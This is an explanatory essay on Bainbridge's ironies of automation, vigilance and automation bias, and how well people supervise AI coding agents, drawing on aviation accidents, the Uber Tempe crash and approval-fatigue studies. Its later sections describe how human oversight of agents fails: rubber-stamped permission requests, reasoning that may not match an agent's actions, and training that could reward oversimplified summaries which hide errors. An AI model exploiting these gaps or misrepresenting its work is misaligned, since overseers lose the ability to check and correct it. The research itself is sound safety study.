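The interface designer Bret Victor (2017), in *Is this the civilization we really want?*, told Carter and Nielsen that he opposed their draft. He questioned, among other things, their claim that research on augmenting intelligence had often competed with AI for money and talented researchers. Victor couldn't think of an example offhand, although he allowed that the two might have competed as guiding ideas. Grudin's account of the rivalry between human-computer interaction and AI gives Carter and Nielsen's claim some support.

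### The 1968 demonstration and its aftermath

Engelbart's laboratory later built much of what Joe had shown, and it also invented the mouse. In December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the laboratory's work at a computer conference in San Francisco, where he and William English also presented a paper. The demonstration, now called "the Mother of All Demos", introduced the audience to interactive computing in which people could follow links between pieces of text and work together over a network. The links were partly inspired by Vannevar Bush, an engineer who in 1945 had proposed the memex, a desk whose owner could join documents into trails.

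The demonstration proved that such a system could work, but not that its users solved harder problems. Engelbart's 1962 report had no evidence of that either. He classed it as speculation without significant experimental results, and called for a test of the hypothesis and a measurement of the gains, "if any". Joe's more impressive figures are fictional, including his claim that three people with the system are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without it.

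Engelbart did propose a test, in which four to six people would develop tools to improve their own programming, since a program either works or doesn't. They would then use those tools to build better ones, a strategy he named bootstrapping. He had earlier favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects, but now he thought that any real gain would be obvious, and that a more scientific approach would be needed only if none had appeared after a year or so. This is a good way to invent tools quickly but a poor way to measure how much they help, because the inventors are also the subjects and the judges.

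Another objection is that the system was too demanding for its users. Joe types by pressing several keys at once, with over a thousand combinations for each hand, and his screen is full of abbreviations that a visitor can't follow. When outsiders insist that nobody should have to program a computer in order to use one, he compares this to excusing the owner of a home workshop from learning to change drill sizes. Engelbart counted training among the four means of augmentation, and was willing to consider systems that took years to learn. Most office workers won't train for years as violinists do, and few organisations adopted the laboratory's whole system. AI agents now meet the outsiders' demand in a way Joe did not foresee, by writing the program for anyone who can describe it.

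Easier tools spread instead. Almost everyone who uses a computer has used a mouse and followed a link, but hardly anyone types in chords. *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*, also from the Doug Engelbart Institute, says that research and the market "took a very different trajectory" and fell far short of what he had laid out. A tool's popularity doesn't show how much more capable it makes people. A program that takes a year to learn may do more for an expert than one that takes ten minutes, but people who are free to quit will rarely use it long enough to find out. Engelbart had predicted that, without a deliberate research effort, new equipment would reach the market slowly and people would change their habits a little at a time. That explains why the whole system did not spread. To show that people lost much as a result, his defenders would need evidence that those who learned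 the system solved problems that users of the easier tools could not.

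## Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Like the SAGE operators whom Licklider described, operators in chemical plants and power stations later ended up helping the machine. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied how such operators think. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that automating an industrial process can "expand rather than eliminate" the problems with its human operator. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

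In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 review with the same main title as Bainbridge's five-page paper, Barry Strauch places the paper in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Investigators found that operator errors had contributed to the accident, and managers, designers and regulators called for removing operators from such systems altogether. Strauch, who investigated accidents for the US National Transportation Safety Board, counted some 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge by late 2016, about three times as many as had cited Wiener and Curry on the flight deck.

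### The argument step by step

In order, the steps are:

1. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest.
2. In a highly automated plant, the rest is mostly watching the automation and taking over when something goes wrong.
3. Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of how the process behaves, and an up-to-date picture of its state.
4. People gain and keep all three by controlling the process themselves, and automation stops them doing that.
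5. People cannot watch for rare events for long.
6. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, so the operator cannot check those decisions as the computer makes them.
7. Automation therefore gives the operator a task that is possible only for someone who is already in control.

The conclusion follows less directly for monitoring than for taking over control, because Bainbridge thought that even operators in manual control notice odd behaviour mainly in the variables they are handling and may miss changes in the others.

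Bainbridge traced the problem to designers who regard operators as unreliable and inefficient. She believed that designers' own errors were a major source of operating problems, although people who had collected figures on this were reluctant to publish them because they were hard to interpret. Designers who try to eliminate the operator also automate only what they know how to automate, which can leave the operator with an "arbitrary collection of tasks". For example, a plant may run and shut down automatically but need people to start it up.

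### What taking over requires

An experienced operator can move a process's output to a new level smoothly and quickly with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing above and below the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the sense of how strongly to act and when, so Bainbridge concluded that a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one".

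When the operator takes over and the output starts to oscillate, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their last adjustment was wrong. Correcting each mistake adds to their workload. Operators also usually take over because something has already gone wrong, which is when they need to be more skilled and less busy than usual.

Knowledge of the process also fades. Bainbridge asked readers to think of a school subject they had once passed an exam in and had not thought about since. People develop knowledge of a process by using it and seeing what happens, so operators who learn it only in a classroom will probably not understand or remember much of it. She reported a concern that automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. If so, a plant can look safe while those people still work there, and its early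 record is weak evidence of how well their successors will cope.

The third requirement is an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to see what the process was doing. Beyond the current readings, this gave them predictions and decisions they could use later, including plans for their own next actions. Researchers now call a large part of this situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on in a system, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. Someone who has to take over an automated plant in a hurry has no time to build up this picture.

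### Watching a machine that decides better

Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Operators were traditionally made to log the readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

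If people can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a human operator can, using more factors and more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no good basis for judging that either, so Bainbridge called the monitoring "an impossible task".

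An operator who could never have calculated the best inflow for a tank can still see that the tank is overflowing, so "impossible" is too strong for some errors. The argument works better for subtle errors, where finding the mistake means making the decision again. It may apply even more strongly to AI systems that learn from examples, since nobody has written down rules for the operator to check against. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), published forty years after Bainbridge's paper, finds her warnings still pertinent to AI and adds new difficulties, including understanding AI systems and seeing their limitations.

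Bainbridge also thought the job was among the worst kinds, because it is very boring and very responsible, yet gives people no chance to acquire the abilities that the responsibility demands. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual, though this is a single anecdote and she did not report their reasons. In a preliminary Dutch study that she summarised, operators had less stress and better health where the process was easy to control, whether by hand or through adequate automation, which suggests that automation as such was not what made people unhappy.

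### The remedies and their costs

Bainbridge considered ways to help the operator and found that most brought back a version of the original problem, but she did not tell engineers to stop automating.

Bainbridge wrote that alarms are necessary wherever somebody has to notice a rare event quickly, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", but that too many flashing red lights confuse people. In 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms sounded almost at once in the control centre in Edmonton, Canada. Strauch recounts that the operators took the alarms for a harmless gap in the flow of oil and twice restarted the pumps to close it, which forced more oil out of the pipe. They held to this diagnosis for over 17 hours, and more than 800,000 gallons spilled. They had called in their supervisors, who agreed with the diagnosis. Bainbridge had warned that a supervisor who is out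 of practice will not be able to take over either.

Displays can show the operator what values the process should have. But the operator is unlikely to watch them if the computer rarely fails, and a computer that can generate the right values could also do the monitoring. Operators used to computer displays are also in trouble if the displays disappear in an emergency. Bainbridge called it "ironic but sensible" to keep the main information on directly wired instruments.

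Bainbridge thought **machines should fail obviously**, because automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for it, so that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control. Strauch describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet on the way to San Francisco. The autopilot held the course by steering increasingly hard against the imbalance, until it reached its limit and disconnected. The aircraft went into a spiralling dive, and the crew recovered seconds before it would have hit the sea. Bainbridge wanted the automation to watch for unusual movements of this kind. People's performance tends to decline gradually when they are overloaded. Comparisons of people and machines had counted this in people's favour, but she thought it would be a mistake to give computers the same quality.

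A slower machine would make decisions at a rate and by methods that the operator can follow. This would give up some of the speed and efficiency that the company bought the computer for.

Operators can maintain their skills through practice. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand briefly in each shift or, "if this suggestion is laughable", giving them a simulator. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires an expensive, realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies. Written procedures can't cover such faults either, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the plant "to provide intelligence".

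The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene and so get little experience. Companies can find this investment hard to justify when training brings in no revenue and the system seems to be working perfectly. The airline whose Boeing 777 crashed while landing at San Francisco in 2013 had been requiring its pilots to use full automation as much as possible, and had discouraged them from flying by hand even occasionally.

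### Advice and displays under the same scrutiny

People usually cite "Ironies of Automation" as a warning against replacing operators. Its last part, which gets less attention, discusses computers that assist an operator who still makes the decisions. This is much closer to augmentation, but Bainbridge was almost as critical of it.

Bainbridge wrote that if a computer gives instructions and the operator only carries them out, the computer might as well activate a more reliable device instead. Advice leaves the operator more choice, but people who follow advice react more slowly, and their actions fit together less well, than when they work out the sequence themselves. They also get "no practice in being 'intelligent'", so by this reasoning people can lose the ability to make decisions even if they approve every one the computer proposes.

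Her doubts about displays were more speculative. Memory research suggested that people remember information better the more they have to think about its meaning. An operator whose display makes a process clear without any thought may therefore learn little about how the process works. If so, a display of the kind Engelbart wanted could help operators understand a process quickly but leave them knowing less about it when the display is unavailable. She offered no experiment comparing these effects, and she accepted that an easily read display always helps with fast reactions.

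Displays that suit normal conditions can also hide abnormal ones. In an accident that Strauch reviews, the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, misread a clearance and reprogrammed the flight computer to go directly to a beacon. The computer then deleted the points in between, as its designers intended. When the controller asked the crew to report passing one of those points, they searched the computer for it repeatedly while the aircraft flew on among the mountains, until it struck one. Pilots of earlier aircraft had to work out their path from charts, which took effort but kept them thinking about where they were.

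Relieving the operator of work had mixed results in the experiments that Bainbridge reviewed. People controlled a single variable better by hand, but an autopilot improved overall control in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots using autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The researchers suggested that the autopilot had freed pilots to think about other things during the emergency. This is a small case of automation augmenting a person who had too much to do. In a third study, computer assistance made results worse because the operators still made all the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's too.

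### Cheap shutdowns, fast failures and time to think

Bainbridge limited her argument to cases where a person has to take over from the automation. In her view, if shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut down automatically. If a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, as it can in a pressurised water reactor, even an operator who knew the plant's exact state could not help, so designers must provide a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If they cannot, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

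Between these extremes, if there are several minutes to work out what is happening, an operator can shut the process down by hand. For somewhat faster failures, highly practised reactions may give the operator more time. The ironies therefore matter most for a process that cannot simply stop and that goes wrong slowly enough for a person to help, but too fast for that person to learn about it from scratch. An aircraft in flight is a good example.

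Bainbridge concluded that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers", and that the difficulty comes when they must work under it. This limits how far her argument applies to office work, where a programmer reviewing a change to a billing system can take an afternoon to understand it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) identifies volume as a different source of pressure. It quotes a prediction by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. A company sets this pace itself, unlike the pace of a chemical reaction, and could slow down. Unless it does, its reviewers are rather like Bainbridge's operators, though they can put a doubtful change aside.

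### Accidents and experiments since 1983

Strauch matched later accidents to the ironies, and one accident follows Bainbridge's prediction about oscillation almost exactly. The captain and staff captain of a cruise ship had set its automatic navigation system for the wrong sea conditions. When the ship began to wander, they widened its steering limits to silence the alarms, then left the bridge to the second mate. He saw the turns growing, did not know the cause, and switched to manual steering, as operators usually learn to do. His steering made the swings larger until the ship leaned 24 degrees, injuring 298 people.

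Three airliners crashed or ran off the runway in about thirty years because the pilots had left airspeed to the automation and stopped checking it. One landed in New York in 1984 some 30 knots too fast. Another, approaching Amsterdam in 2009, slowed from a selected 144 knots to 107, too slow to stay in the air. The third was the 777 at San Francisco. Its automation had not malfunctioned, but it had stopped controlling the speed in response to something the pilots did, and they didn't know this could happen. Strauch found it remarkable that such accidents kept happening in an industry that studies them so thoroughly.

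These cases show that the ironies are real but not how common they are. Strauch chose accidents that fitted the ironies, and investigations are rarely published when operators take over successfully. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues admit that their thirty-year retrospective, *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?* (2012), has the same weakness. They reviewed reported cases from three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable while the ironies persisted. They also described a new irony in cloud computing, where a company rents computing power over the internet. Renting is so cheap that developers can bypass company procedures to do it, and they may end up with less dependable systems.

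Bainbridge's argument implies that people cope worse with a failure when the machine had been doing more, which experiments can test. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their earlier analysis of 18 studies supported it. More automation was associated with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and worse performance when the automation failed. However, hardly any of those studies observed professional operators in a realistic setting.

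Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) tested trained crews in a simulated nuclear control room and did not find the predicted effect. Crews that had more computer help with their operating procedures handled faults no worse than those with less. Wickens and colleagues objected that a valve in the plant had failed while the computer kept working, so it is unsurprising that more help from the computer did no harm. They added that the study had few crews and no measure of routine performance, and that the crews' own ratings did show the effect. The objection about the valve seems fair, but it only removes a piece of evidence against the effect. The prediction still rests mainly on laboratory studies, and Wickens and colleagues consider it an open question whether it applies to real workplaces.

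### Fewer accidents with more automation

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from aviation, the industry where so many of the accidents happened. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built airliners into four generations by cockpit technology. The rates below are the latest ten-year averages available for each generation.

| Generation | In service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights |
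|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early automatic flight systems | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Electronic controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 |

Automation cannot explain all of this sixtyfold fall. The figures for the two oldest generations are decades old, and Airbus also credits regulation, training and a stronger safety culture. Comparing the third and fourth generations is fairer because both are still flying, although Airbus has an interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79 per cent of the fourth generation's flights in 2025. The analysis also leaves out the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators have not yet settled the cause. Including it would not change the order of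 the generations. The fourth generation made about 21 million flights in 2025 alone, so one more accident could add at most 0.05 to its rate.

The kinds of accident that declined also point to technology. The third generation of aircraft introduced terrain warnings and better navigation displays, and its crews flew aircraft into the ground while still in control of them at a rate 87 per cent lower than in the second. The fourth introduced computers that override dangerous commands, and its rate of loss of control in flight was 91 per cent lower than the third's. Strauch reports that in 1983 it was not unusual for the United States to have two or three major air accidents a year, whereas when he wrote, its most recent fatal jet accident had been in 2013. He credits warnings of terrain, weather and other aircraft, as well as more reliable equipment and better training, but still considers the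 ironies unresolved.

Bainbridge's argument is consistent with aviation's improved safety record. She claimed that automation does not necessarily remove the human operator's difficulties, not that it makes a system more dangerous overall. A crew may be worse at handling a rare failure and still be much safer if the failure is rare enough. Several of the safety improvements also resemble what she recommended. A terrain warning, for example, alerts pilots to an event that people can't be relied on to notice, and leaves them to fly the aircraft. The aviation figures do weaken any argument that cites her paper as proof that partial automation is a mistake.

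Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, come close to that position. They build on the psychologist James Reason, who called supervising a machine a "catch-22" because operators can take over only if they are in practice, and on Don Norman, who advised designers in 1990 to either improve automation or remove it. Their "cliff-edge" principle is to keep the person in active control until a machine can do the whole task with perfect reliability, and then to hand it over completely. Until then, the machine's sensors could inform the person. For example, a car that can measure the distance to the vehicle in front would display it and leave the braking to the driver.

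This would avoid the problem of taking over, but Young and Stanton acknowledge that imperfect automation may still have fewer accidents than distracted drivers. They cite modelling in which cars only slightly safer than human drivers save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. Aviation also did the opposite of what they recommend, automating one function after another, and its accident rate kept falling. They reply that pilots are much better trained than drivers, which may well explain the difference. If so, the safety of partial automation depends heavily on whether operators get training like a pilot's, and most people who use AI systems get no comparable training.

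### Dekker's wider use of the idea

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, has applied the idea to his own profession. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, define an irony as a solution that makes its problem larger. This definition is narrower than Bainbridge's but fits most of her examples. They argue that training, procedures and design can all backfire when specialists treat the variability of human behaviour as a defect. Designers plan for work as they imagine it, and people have to adapt when the actual work differs.

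Their clearest example is a new patient monitor in an operating theatre. It was supposed to reduce the staff's work, but it worked only because they did extra work. Before each operation, they had to go through an elaborate routine of plugging in cables, labelling channels and rearranging windows to get a screen on which they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call this the "normal" screen.

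Hollnagel and Dekker also discuss the substitution principle, an assumption they say Bainbridge did not address explicitly. It is the idea that a designer can replace a person with a machine without changing anything else in the system. This works for parts that don't affect each other. Bainbridge's paper is in effect a long counterexample, because an operator who stops controlling the process also stops learning about it. The human factors definition of automation makes this assumption easy to make because it leaves out the operator.

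### The remedies applied to AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to people who supervise AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their evidence is weaker than the evidence from aviation, since much of it consists of early studies and developers' own accounts. Some of the behaviour is familiar, though, such as experienced programmers treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

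Several of the remedies adapt Bainbridge's. People would regularly do the underlying work without AI, just as she proposed that operators control the plant by hand. The agent would stop before consequential actions and present related changes together, so that a person can follow them. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a danger that did not exist in a chemical plant in 1983. Developers may use people's approvals as evidence of success when they train the next version of an agent. If tired overseers approve whatever is easy to skim, training can favour confident, oversimplified summaries, which make mistakes harder for the next overseer to spot.

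They disagree with Bainbridge about one remedy. They suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to find out whether the overseer catches them. Bainbridge considered something similar as a cure for inattention, but advised against making the computer fail more often on purpose because operators would stop trusting it. Telling overseers afterwards which errors were planted might protect their trust in the agent. Overseers would also learn to expect errors more often than the agent makes them, which may not be a bad thing when their job is to look for errors.

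## Why people miss the errors of machines they supervise

Bainbridge argued that nobody can keep effective watch over a machine that rarely fails. Researchers have since separated several reasons for this, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Four of them are easy to confuse:

- Vigilance decline is a fall in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they keep watch.
- Complacency is checking a usually reliable machine too little to catch its rare failures.
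- Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or its silence, against other available evidence.
- Lost situation awareness is the lack of the up-to-date picture that Bainbridge's operators needed before they could take over.

A programmer who reviews an AI agent's changes to a billing system could have any of these problems. After two hours of reading, they may look at a mistake and not see it. They may skip a file because the last forty were fine, or notice that a refund looks wrong but accept it because the tests pass. Or they may learn that customers are being overcharged and not know which of the week's changes caused it.

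### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, Royal Air Force observers spent long flights over the Bay of Biscay watching radar screens for German U-boats. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but according to *Workload Transition*, they missed more signals the longer they watched. The air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job. Observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps against a plain white background and had to report the occasional double jump. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, describe a steep drop in detection during the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch, followed by a slower decline. Radar operators lost about 10 to 15 per cent of their efficiency in half an hour, and the air force made their shifts much shorter.

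A half-hour break, a telephone call or performance feedback could reduce or even eliminate the decline in observers' vigilance. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*), which suggests that employers are unlikely to solve the problem by telling people to concentrate.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. In signal detection theory, each event makes an impression of some strength on the observer, who reports a signal when the impression exceeds a threshold. The observer's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average signal and the average non-signal, measured in standard deviations. With normal distributions, a d′ of 2 and a threshold halfway between the averages, an observer detects 84 per cent of signals and raises a false alarm on 16 per cent of non-signals. If the threshold rises by half a standard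 deviation, detections fall to 69 per cent and false alarms to 7 per cent. If d′ falls to 1.5 instead and the threshold does not change, detections also fall to 69 per cent, but false alarms stay at 16 per cent.

People may miss more errors because they have become reluctant to report what they see, or because they see less. Early experiments by Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory pointed to reluctance, while others by Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor pointed to lower sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate add a third possibility, that observers stop looking for a while and so report neither real signals nor false ones. A reluctant reviewer still notices odd things but lets them go, perhaps because raising a doubt means stopping work. Making it easier to raise a doubt might help that reviewer, but not one who has stopped looking.

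### Trusting the machine and losing track

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied people who did several tasks at once in a simulation while a computer handled one of them. People missed more of the computer's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They caught many more failures when watching the computer was their only task, which suggests that complacency depends partly on where people choose to direct their limited attention.

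That choice is sometimes sensible. Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches half of all errors, and a missed error takes ten hours to repair. Checking then saves time only if the machine makes errors in more than one in 60 changes. Someone who stops checking a machine that errs once in 200 changes is complacent only if an error could do much more damage than ten hours of work can repair. A low rate of checking alone therefore doesn't show complacency.

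In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 1999 experiment on automation bias, all participants did a simulated flight task with accurate instruments, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid tended to miss events it did not flag, and to follow its advice when the instruments showed it was wrong. Participants without the aid did better in those cases. Automation bias differs from complacency because a biased person may have the contrary evidence in front of them, but the two overlap in practice. For example, someone who approves a bad command without reading it could be showing either.

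In a study by Endsley and Kiris (1995), participants made navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from a computer, which then failed. After full automation, people understood the situation less well and took longer to decide for themselves. Endsley and Kiris attributed this largely to the change from actively working on the problem to passively following the computer's solution. A break would not help, because a rested person still has to work out what has been going on.

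### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed. The official investigation report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an unusually complete record of what the software and the operator did.

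The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and it disregarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it never predicted her path. Uber had also not programmed it to expect pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software identified an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had set it to delay braking for a second in such cases, to allow for false alarms and let the operator take over. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

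The operator's phone was streaming a television show. A camera in the car showed that she looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, which the NTSB thought was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

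The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of complacency. It cited research showing that people detect failures less often in systems that seldom fail, and she had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Vigilance decline explains little, because she had set up the phone at the start of the trip. Automation bias doesn't fit well either, since she was not comparing the software's behaviour with what she could see of the road. But she was also breaking a company rule against using phones, and calling this complacency can make a deliberate choice sound like a lapse.

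About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to an alarm, but there was none before the fatal collision.

Uber had also made a lapse more likely and harder to catch. It had cut the operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely looked at the camera recordings. The NTSB listed the company's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor.

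### Silent defects in an agent's code

An AI agent can also make mistakes without setting off an alarm. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Several had noticed they were being careless only when something went wrong. One said that a citation to a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it".

The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and an agent that wrote the code. The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct once, contained a silent defect once and failed visibly once. Code with a silent defect passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before submitting it. Participants had been told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

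In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the error, because the balance should have been zero. Running the supplied example again might not have revealed it.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28 per cent) and 18 of 35 in the second (51 per cent). Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions turned out. Declining vigilance can't be the main reason they missed defects, since they did better later in the session.

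Most of those who missed defects had made some effort. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants did more checking than they had to. But in 23 tasks the extra checking was generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its code. In 40 tasks they looked into a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. Five times, the evidence was on the screen but the participant didn't realise what it meant. Participants were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, so their improvement came mostly from aiming their checks better and understanding the results.

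Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, and seeing their first-round results barely changed these ratings. Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. When they dealt with the defect, they also spent more of their time without typing, as one would expect of somebody reading or thinking.

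Much of this looks like automation bias, with a passed check playing the same role as the aid's silence in Skitka's experiment. One participant said that when the tests and checks both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." Some of it comes from a lack of knowledge, since several people accepted code they could not have written or fully understood.

Overall, participants were about as likely to catch a silent defect after a visible failure (40 per cent) as before one (39 per cent). But they caught 12 of 24 when the silent defect came immediately after the failure, and only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If this difference is real, a single success is enough to undo the extra care that a failure prompts. However, the 11 tasks came from six people, and three more catches would have raised that rate from 9 to 36 per cent. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with success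 rates from 8 to 75 per cent. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call it suggestive.

The experiment may overstate or understate how well people catch errors at work. The agent's first attempt was wrong in two thirds of the tasks, which should have made participants more suspicious than a good agent would have. But nothing real depended on the code, and one participant admitted to checking less for that reason.

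### Ninety-seven per cent approval

Many coding agents ask for permission before running a command on the user's computer, such as one that deletes files. Developers may see dozens or hundreds of these requests a day. This can lead to approval fatigue, where they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The best figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which explains a change to the company's own coding agent. Users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. This alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. Users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had created a standing rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive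 sessions started with permission requests switched off entirely.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

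That decline looks like Mackworth's curve, but it could equally be complacency, since testers who see one harmless request after another learn that the next will probably be harmless. The two would need different remedies, because a break should relieve tiredness but may not stop people expecting safe commands. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, where a deleted file would have done them no harm, so 13.6 per cent may be too low for people working on their own projects.

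An automated check built by Anthropic blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and its success rate did not fall as sessions got longer. The testers caught six of the 116 commands it let through, so adding their judgement would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Anthropic has a stake in this comparison, but the gap is far too large for that to matter much.

The company had already found that people give agents more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder reported in 2026 that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, at a rate of about 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may have moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That could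 be a better use of attention, but an interruption can also mean the user has changed their mind.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents need supervision while they run, because they can take harmful or irreversible actions and no developer can list all their possible failures in advance. But the user then has to get something done while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe and correct, and whether it is likely to have side effects. The information needed to judge this includes the agent's plans, its stated reasoning, the tools it uses and the data it passes to them, and it appears faster than anyone can read it. The stated reasoning can also mislead, since it may not match what drove the agent's actions.

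Their summary, "oversight degrades the overseer", covers effects on very different timescales. In Anthropic's experiment, people did worse within one session, and a night's sleep might well reverse that. A lasting loss of skill would be much more serious, and needs different evidence. The argument also depends on how people work. A developer who writes half the code and has an agent write the rest may keep all the abilities needed to supervise it.

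One of the three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as the work unfolds. They also think that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Their distinction between search engines and agents seems right, but the experienced Claude Code users appear to have adapted in some way, whether or not they are catching more errors.

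Others say better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but explanations can be wrong, and people rarely study them closely. Better software also can't stop a manager from assigning reviews to someone who doesn't understand the work or has already been reviewing for six hours.

The last objection is that supervision will become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI systems do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues consider this unproven, and think that training systems on the approvals of tired overseers could make matters worse. They don't show that better training methods can't avoid this, but someone has to supervise the agents that companies use now.

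### What European law expects of overseers

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, developers must design high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, override or disregard it, and intervene. They must also stay alert to automation bias.

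Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, objects that people can't do what rules of this kind assume. Mitchell and colleagues cite him and make a similar complaint that the rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone realistically can at each decision. If Green is right, oversight rules may even do harm, because an organisation could adopt an unreliable system on the grounds that a person checks its decisions, then blame that person when a bad decision gets through.

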